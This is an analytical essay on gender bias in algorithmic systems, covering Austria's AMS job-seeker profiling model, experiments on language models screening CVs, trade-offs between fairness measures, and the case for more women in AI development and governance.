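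A lower score could lead to more help, because the AMS intended to concentrate support on people in the middle group. Anyone with a short-term chance above 66% would get less support, and anyone with less than a 25% chance of 180 days' work in two years would go to outside providers. If the reference man had been registered as unemployed once in the previous four years, his score would rise by 0.65 and his chance to 68%, putting him in the top group. An otherwise identical woman would have a 65% chance and stay in the middle group, where she could get more support than he could. Near the lower threshold, however, the deduction for being a woman could exclude her from the AMS's own programmes.

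The AMS argued that the model described the labour market and did not create it. Its spokeswoman Beate Sprenger told Jungle World that "the algorithm reflects the real situation on the labour market". This argument is serious because, if women do have worse chances, a model that ignores this will overestimate their chances, and some women who need help won't get it.

Critics reply that the real situation includes past discrimination, and that a public body shouldn't use it to ration help. A simpler objection is that Holl and colleagues applied the care variable only to women, so a father with sole care of three children got no deduction. Mothers may well fare worse than fathers in the labour market, but the modellers could have estimated a separate deduction for each. They decided that men's care duties were irrelevant, which is the sort of hidden choice Köszegi describes.

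Anti-discrimination law is of limited use against a score like this. Fröhlich and Spiecker (2019) point out in *Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* that the law applies to the decision that disadvantages someone, not to the calculation behind it.

Most early criticism, such as *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, relied on documents about the system. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) tested the version for young adults on data from real people, using 30% of a sample of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. With the 66% threshold, the model misclassified about a third of them. Young women in the test data were nine percentage points more likely to find work than young men, but the model exaggerated this advantage. Among people who did not find work, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be wrongly placed in the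 high-chance group. Women who needed support were therefore more likely to miss out on it because the model overestimated their chances.

A reader who saw only the −0.14 coefficient would have expected the opposite. The result comes from about 200 young people in one city, and the model for young adults had its own coefficients, so it is weak evidence of how a 45-year-old mother in Tyrol would fare. But it shows that one coefficient is not enough to tell whom a model will harm.

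The system is now legal but no longer in use. The Austrian data protection authority banned it in August 2020, months before its planned national launch. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the highest administrative court, ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the judges reasoned that the score was not a prohibited automated decision because advisers could overrule it. The authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. By the time of the ruling, the AMS had deleted everything, and its head, Johannes Kopf, confirmed in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that he would not revive the project.

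The court's reasoning depends on advisers being willing to disagree with the computer. If Köszegi's general claim about trust is right, they would disagree less often than the judges assumed.

### CV screening by language models

The AMS model learned from records of who found work, whereas large language models learn from enormous amounts of text. Recent experiments mostly find that these language models favor women when they screen job applications. One might expect them to favor men, because much of the text they learn from is full of stereotypes.

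Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest of these tests. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote pairs of applications that differed only in the gender of the applicant's name. Each of 13 models then decided whether to offer applicants a telephone interview, for 48,048 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose men more often, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models chose women more often, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no gap. These differences are mostly small, but an employer with 100,000 applicants would notice a gap of two points.

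Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also examined pay. They combined 120 real CVs with different names or pronouns and gave them to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. In separate questions, they asked the models to rate the candidate, decide whether to hire, and name a salary. Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to get the job than men with identical CVs. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The pay gap over all industries was under three cents in the dollar. It was largest for consulting jobs scored by Mistral, where women were offered 89 cents for each dollar offered to men. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. The models are old because the work began as a 2024 master's thesis.

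Other researchers have found the same preference. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites a test by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. It also cites a contrary result from Sivakaminathan and Musi, who found that job advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT's assessments of candidates followed the same gendered framing.

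Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from alignment, the later training companies use to steer a model's behaviour. Their claim of a reversal between generations is weakly supported because it depends on a single model from 2023. Gerszberg and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, and almost all their results on hiring and qualifications favoured women, so the wording of the question probably matters as well as the model's age.

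These experiments contradict the simple claim that AI repeats past discrimination, at least for the choice between two identical CVs. They support Köszegi's broader point that builders' decisions shape the result, since companies seem to have changed the direction of the bias without meaning to favour women in hiring. A preference for women is still gender bias, because the task does not justify it. The low salary offers suggest that a model can overcorrect on one question and keep the old stereotype on another.

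Stereotypes persist. Dylan Walsh reports that a study in *Nature* of 1.4 million online images and videos and nine language models found that they portrayed women as younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the experiments can't detect discrimination through proxies, which was how Gild's system disadvantaged women. If two CVs are identical except for the name, neither can contain a parental-leave gap or five years of part-time work that the other lacks. The experiments also tested general-purpose models, not the commercial products that employers buy. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against women as well as Black and older applicants. The claims are so far unproven, but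 the case may produce evidence about software in actual use.

### Proxies and balanced data

Two other contributors to Meinungsbarometer.info's 2023 debate explain why deleting gender from the data often fails to remove bias. Nicola Marsden, who studies the social side of computing at Heilbronn University, wants to keep gender visible and to collect enough data on every gender. She argues that if developers leave it out, gender still affects the results through proxies. Her example is lending software that ignored gender but still lent less to women because it used factors that correlated with gender.

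Aljoscha Burchardt of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence agrees that deleting gender information is difficult, since parental leave in a CV usually hints at the applicant's gender. He is more concerned with the trade-off between fairness and overall performance. If a company has far more data on men than on women, it can train on all its data and get a system that is better overall but works less well for women, or it can train on only a balanced part and bring the system "down" to an equal level. Synthetic data might help, but he doesn't present any of this as easy.

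The AMS case shows that Marsden's advice needs to distinguish between keeping gender in the records so that auditors can compare errors and using it to calculate the score. The AMS kept gender visible but used it to lower women's scores. Achterhold and colleagues could find the 19-point difference only because they knew which people were women.

Burchardt's trade-off also appeared in their results. One of their corrections adjusted the AMS model's predictions to make its error rates similar for women and men. It almost closed the gap, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%. But among people who found no work, the share wrongly placed in the high-chance group rose from 7% to 11%, so more people who needed support would have gone without it. Other corrections offered better compromises, but none gave the best result on every measure.

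### Conflicting measures of fairness

Köszegi ends her statement by claiming that gender-sensitive and inclusive AI is solely a question of our values, not of technical feasibility. A mathematical objection is that an imperfect model can't satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once when the predicted outcome occurs more often in one group than in another.

Suppose 60 of 100 unemployed men and 40 of 100 unemployed women will find work without help. A model gives some people a high score, which means they get no support. In both versions below, it gives a high score to 75% of the men and 75% of the women who will find work without help.

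| | Version 1: men | Version 1: women | Version 2: men | Version 2: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find work and have a high score | 45 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Find no work but have a high score | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Share of high scores that are correct | 75% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| Share of those without work who wrongly have a high score | 37.5% | 17% | 25% | 25% |

In version 1, three quarters of both the men and the women who get a high score find work. But men who need help miss out on it more than twice as often as women who need it. Version 2 removes that difference, but a high score is then less reliable for women.

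Better programming can't get round this. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of successful job seekers with a high score, and *c* the share of high scores that are correct. Per person in the group, the correct high scores come to *t* × *p*. There are (1 − *c*)/*c* wrong ones for every correct one. Dividing the wrong ones by the share of people who find no work, 1 − *p*, gives the rate of wrongly withheld help:

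wrongly withheld help = *t* × (1 − *c*)/*c* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *t* and *c* are the same for women and men but *p* is not, the result must differ, unless the model's high scores are never wrong or it never picks out anybody who will succeed. Both versions of the example also fail another common measure, which requires that equal shares of women and men get a high score.

So feasibility limits what developers can promise, and "solely" is too strong. But the proof also helps Köszegi's case, because mathematics can't settle the choice between version 1 and version 2. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to give women less reliable scores or to withhold help from more men who need it, and that is a question of values. The proof is also no excuse for a badly biased system, since a model can be unfair by every measure and still be greatly improved.

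The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best a vague connection to what happens to people, and that one has to examine the organisation using it. The AMS case supports this. A wrongly high score harmed a job seeker only because the AMS planned to give people with high scores less help, and it could have changed that rule without changing the model.

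## Whether more women in AI development and governance would reduce bias

In her 2023 statement for Meinungsbarometer.info, Köszegi argues that stereotypes keep women out of technical education and therefore technical professions. As a result, she says, men develop AI mainly for men, and the systems are biased. She calls for massive efforts to make gender justice, diversity and inclusion a priority in development teams, for the sake of both quality and fairness.

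People often conflate three arguments for having more women in AI development and governance: women should have a fair chance of getting good jobs in AI, mixed teams might build less biased products, and decisions that affect everyone are hard to defend if men make nearly all of them. The argument about products bears most directly on bias, but unlike the argument about jobs, it would fail if mixed teams built the same software as all-male ones.

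### The UNESCO report

Köszegi's source is UNESCO's *I'd Blush if I Could*, which she dates to 2018, although it came out in May 2019. The title is the answer that Apple's voice assistant Siri, which had a female voice, used to give to a sexist insult. EQUALS's *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a partner organisation's page on the report, adds that Apple had replaced the answer with a flatter one by April 2019. UNESCO blamed the female names and submissive manner of such assistants on the near absence of women from the teams that build them, according to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*

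It is plausible that more women in AI development and governance would reduce bias, but this is untested. A company may choose a female voice for its assistant because it expects customers to like one, and a mixed team with the same instructions might have built the same assistant. Köszegi says the Berkeley and AI Now reports show the consequences of AI being developed by men. Those reports describe biased systems but don't compare mixed teams with male ones, so they can't show that the lack of women caused the bias.

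The link between stereotypes and education has better support. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Geschlechterdifferenzen in Österreich* (Bergmann, Leitner and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Austrian research institutes L&R Sozialforschung and IHS, reports that girls in the eighth school year scored 513 points in an international test of computer skills and boys 498. Boys were slightly ahead in mathematics. Ability can't explain why even girls who do very well in a technical or scientific subject are less likely to aim for a career in it than boys with middling results.

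Digital Watch's *UNESCO issues recommendations to address gender bias in AI applications* mentions a finding in UNESCO's report that the countries with the most gender equality have the lowest proportion of women going into information and communication technology (ICT). If stereotypes alone kept women out of ICT, one would expect the opposite. Equal laws may not change the idea that computing is for men, or women in these countries may feel freer to choose something they prefer.

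### How many women work in AI

Bergmann and colleagues put women's share at about a fifth at almost every stage in Austria.

| Group in Austria | Year | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bachelor's degrees at public universities | 2023/24 | 18% |
| AI-related master's degrees at public universities | 2023/24 | 22% |
| Enrolments in AI-related bachelor's programmes | 2024/25 | 22% |
| ICT specialists in work | 2024 | 21% |
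| "AI talent" | 2024 | 19% |

Women earn 57% of all bachelor's degrees but a much smaller share in AI fields, from 9% in software development to 32% in mathematics. The "AI talent" figure is the least certain, because it comes from online career profiles and the researchers inferred gender from first names. On this measure Austria came last of 26 EU countries, while Latvia had 45% and Finland 43%. Finland usually ranks near the top for gender equality, so the pattern UNESCO described does not always hold.

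Köszegi's 2025 slides for the BMFWF put women's share of AI research at 12%, citing UNESCO (2019). That figure probably goes back to a 2018 count by the magazine Wired and the company Element AI, which found that 12% of contributors to three large machine-learning conferences were women. *AI's Gender Imbalance* reports that count and a 2019 Element AI review of 21 conferences, which found a share of 18%. By 2022, one in four researchers publishing on AI worldwide was a woman, according to the World Bank's *Bridging the AI divide Breaking down barriers*.

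The 12% figure was therefore out of date for AI research by 2025. But the three counts cover different people, so they don't show that women's share has doubled. The Austrian figures aren't directly comparable with the 12% either, because they describe graduates and workers, not researchers. The only figure Bergmann and colleagues found for Austrian AI researchers was an estimate of 14% from 2017. The clearest evidence of change is for ICT specialists in Austria, among whom women's share rose from 14.3% in 2015 to 21.1% in 2024. At this pace, parity would take more than 35 years.

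So "by men" is a fair description, but "for men" is harder to defend, at least for generative AI. In 2025, 42% of men and 37% of women in Austria had used it in the previous three months, and the gap had shrunk within a year from about seven percentage points to about four. Among users, almost equal shares of women and men used it privately, but men were much more likely to write code with it (about 25% against 6%). 36% of men said they knew a lot about AI, against about a quarter of women. Most of these products clearly have a large female market, although women may still get worse results from a product they use as often as men do.

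### A fair chance of good jobs

A low share of women does not prove that anyone treated them unfairly, because some may prefer other work, as the Zurich researchers suggested about academic careers. The case for fair access therefore depends on whether women face barriers, and the Austrian data offer some evidence that they do. Of the students who began a university ICT degree in 2013/14, 21% of the women and 29% of the men had a bachelor's degree in the field by their thirteenth semester. About a third of each group had given up studying, but 25% of the women had completed a degree in another subject, compared with 12% of the men.

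Many of the women who left computing were therefore capable of finishing a degree. Bergmann and colleagues review research that links such departures to weak preparation in mathematics, low confidence, isolation, lack of recognition and the expectation that the work won't fit with a family. Full-time norms and frequent overtime make this expectation realistic. Universities and employers can change several of these conditions, so the low share of women is not only a matter of preference.

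The history of programming is also evidence against explaining the gender gap by talent. Regina Ammicht-Quinn, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, points out in the Meinungsbarometer.info debate that programming was women's work from the 1940s to the 1960s. People thought women were especially suited to it because they could write recipes and knitting patterns. The work had little prestige, and the credit went to the men who built the machines.

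The sociologist Justyna Stypińska argues in *The gender gap in AI* that inclusion must rest on the principle of equality, not on claims that women make AI better or fairer, since nobody asks men to justify their presence this way. This is right as a matter of justice. It is also prudent, because an employer who hires women to remove bias has a reason to stop if the bias remains.

### Better products

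A field experiment tested whether women write less biased algorithms. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicted people's mathematics scores from biographical details like those in a job application, and then apply it to 20,000 new people. Women made up 29% of the engineers. About 80% of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the others were freelancers.

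Cowgill and colleagues assigned the engineers at random to four groups. The biased training data left out part of the population. According to the abstract of *Biased Programmers?* (2020), this sample contained people who fitted common expectations about who is good at mathematics. Cowgill and colleagues knew the true scores from an OECD test of adults, so they could measure the error in each prediction. They also ran each algorithm on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

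| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | Comparison group |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | Reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly through less variance and not less bias |
| Biased | Reminder and a short paper on correcting the sample | Less bias if engineers understood the paper, but most did not follow it and did worse than with the reminder alone |

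Cowgill and colleagues found that training data mattered most. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort when they had good material. The researchers found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, by engineers from minorities, or by engineers who scored low on a psychological test of unconscious bias about gender and careers.

One result does favour mixed teams. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to resemble each other, so averaging their predictions repeated the same mistakes. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions worked better. The reason is simple statistics. Suppose two engineers' errors have the same variance *v*, and *r* is the correlation between them. The error of their average then has the variance

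*v* × (1 + *r*)/2

If *r* is 0.8, averaging removes only 10% of the variance. If *r* is 0.2, it removes 40%. (These correlations are invented for illustration.)

Averaging two engineers' algorithms can improve accuracy without reducing gender bias. If both algorithms underestimate women by five points, so does their average, even if their other errors differ. Averaging reduces a bias only if the two algorithms differ in how they treat women. The experiment therefore supports Köszegi's claim about quality better than her claim about fairness. The distinction is easy to miss, and VentureBeat had to correct its headline and article after misinterpreting the findings.

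The experiment found no evidence of a difference, but it could have missed a modest one, because about 116 women took part, or roughly 29 in each group if they were evenly spread. Most of the engineers were also near the start of their careers. Real teams usually build one algorithm together instead of averaging several, and colleagues may ignore a useful objection from a woman with token status.

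Köszegi has a stronger reply, which is that the engineers in the experiment didn't make the choices where she locates much of the bias. Cowgill and colleagues chose the task, the goal and the training data, and the engineers only had to write the algorithm. At Gild, for example, somebody decided that time spent on GitHub was a sign of a good programmer. A colleague with small children might have objected, and such a colleague is more likely to be a woman, though a father could have made the same objection. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens. Its finding about data is compatible with Köszegi's view, because in a company somebody has to choose the data.

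### Other people who shape a system

Programmers often don't make those choices either. Carstensen and Ganz (2023), in *Gendered AI*, analysed 178 articles on AI, gender and work published in German newspapers and news magazines between 2015 and 2021. The usual explanation for bias in this coverage was that young white male developers build their prejudices into the machine, and the usual remedy was more diverse teams.

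Carstensen and Ganz think the argument for more women in AI development overstates developers' power. A system also depends on the people who have the product idea, set the budget, prepare the data, sell the software and buy it, and on the law. They call it naive to single out one group, and doubt that diversity is the solution it appears to be. They think legislation, audits and employees' rights to a say when their employer introduces new technology are likely to matter a great deal.

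They criticize the German press, not Köszegi, who says that bias can enter at any point from conception to evaluation. But their criticism applies to the last step of her argument, where she moves from biased systems to the make-up of development teams. If a company judges a recruitment tool only by how much time it saves, a gender-balanced team of programmers will have trouble making it fair.

Swetlana Franken, a professor of business in Bielefeld who also took part in the Meinungsbarometer.info debate, wants mixed teams and wants women to test the results. She also doubts that having more women is enough, but her reason is that women hold unconscious prejudices against women too. This fits what Cowgill and colleagues found. Testing by women may be the more promising of her two proposals, because even prejudiced testers can notice when the product works badly for them.

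Ammicht-Quinn says AI needs more women and minorities, but equally needs everyone who works in the field or influences its economics to be more aware of discrimination. Her example is software meant to detect child neglect, which relies on records such as applications for social assistance. Poor families appear more often in these records, so the software may confuse poor parents with bad ones. A team with equal numbers of well-paid women and men could easily overlook this.

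Her point about awareness is sensible, but the reminder in the experiment, a simple attempt to create awareness, did little to reduce bias, much like the legal reminder in Keinert's hiring experiment in Vienna. Engineers who understood how to correct the data did better. Awareness probably has to come with technical skill and enough time to use it. In an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Ammicht-Quinn calls diverse development departments an important tool but not the only one, and adds professional ethics, audits by public authorities and accessible ways to appeal against decisions.

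### Who decides

The question of legitimacy is more pressing for women's role in governance than for their role in programming. Ammicht-Quinn argues in the same interview that developing AI amounts to developing society, so women should naturally take part as equals. On this view, a decision by an almost entirely male group is objectionable even if a mixed group would have made the same decision.

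Köszegi's own account of algorithms supports this argument. If choosing between measures of fairness is a question of values, both women and men have a stake in the choice. The experiment with engineers does not undermine the argument, which does not depend on women choosing better.

The European expert group to which Köszegi belonged made diversity, non-discrimination and fairness one of the seven requirements in its 2019 guidelines. The group asks developers to avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible and consult the people those systems affect. It also encourages hiring people from diverse backgrounds, cultures and disciplines to bring in a wider range of opinions. These recommendations are broader than a call for more women, and the consultation includes people who will never work in AI.

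Research institutions fall well short of gender balance. Stypińska examined six leading German AI centres and found that women held about 20% of the seats on advisory boards and on steering committees. Five of the six centres had only male directors. Women made up between 9% and 30% of research group leaders and principal investigators, depending on the centre, and about 80% of office and administrative staff. Only two centres had published an official document on gender equality.

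Through her seats on Austria's national AI advisory boards, Köszegi can influence what researchers work on and which risks they take seriously. She also belongs to the City of Vienna's pool of AI advisers.

Equal numbers of women and men would make such bodies more representative only in terms of gender. A female professor of computer science does not speak for a 55-year-old clerk who may lose her job, and nobody elected the professor to do so. The clerk may gain more from being consulted before an employer or a job service buys an AI system, and from a right to challenge the system's decision about her. Both measures can be introduced before women make up half of the people who build AI.
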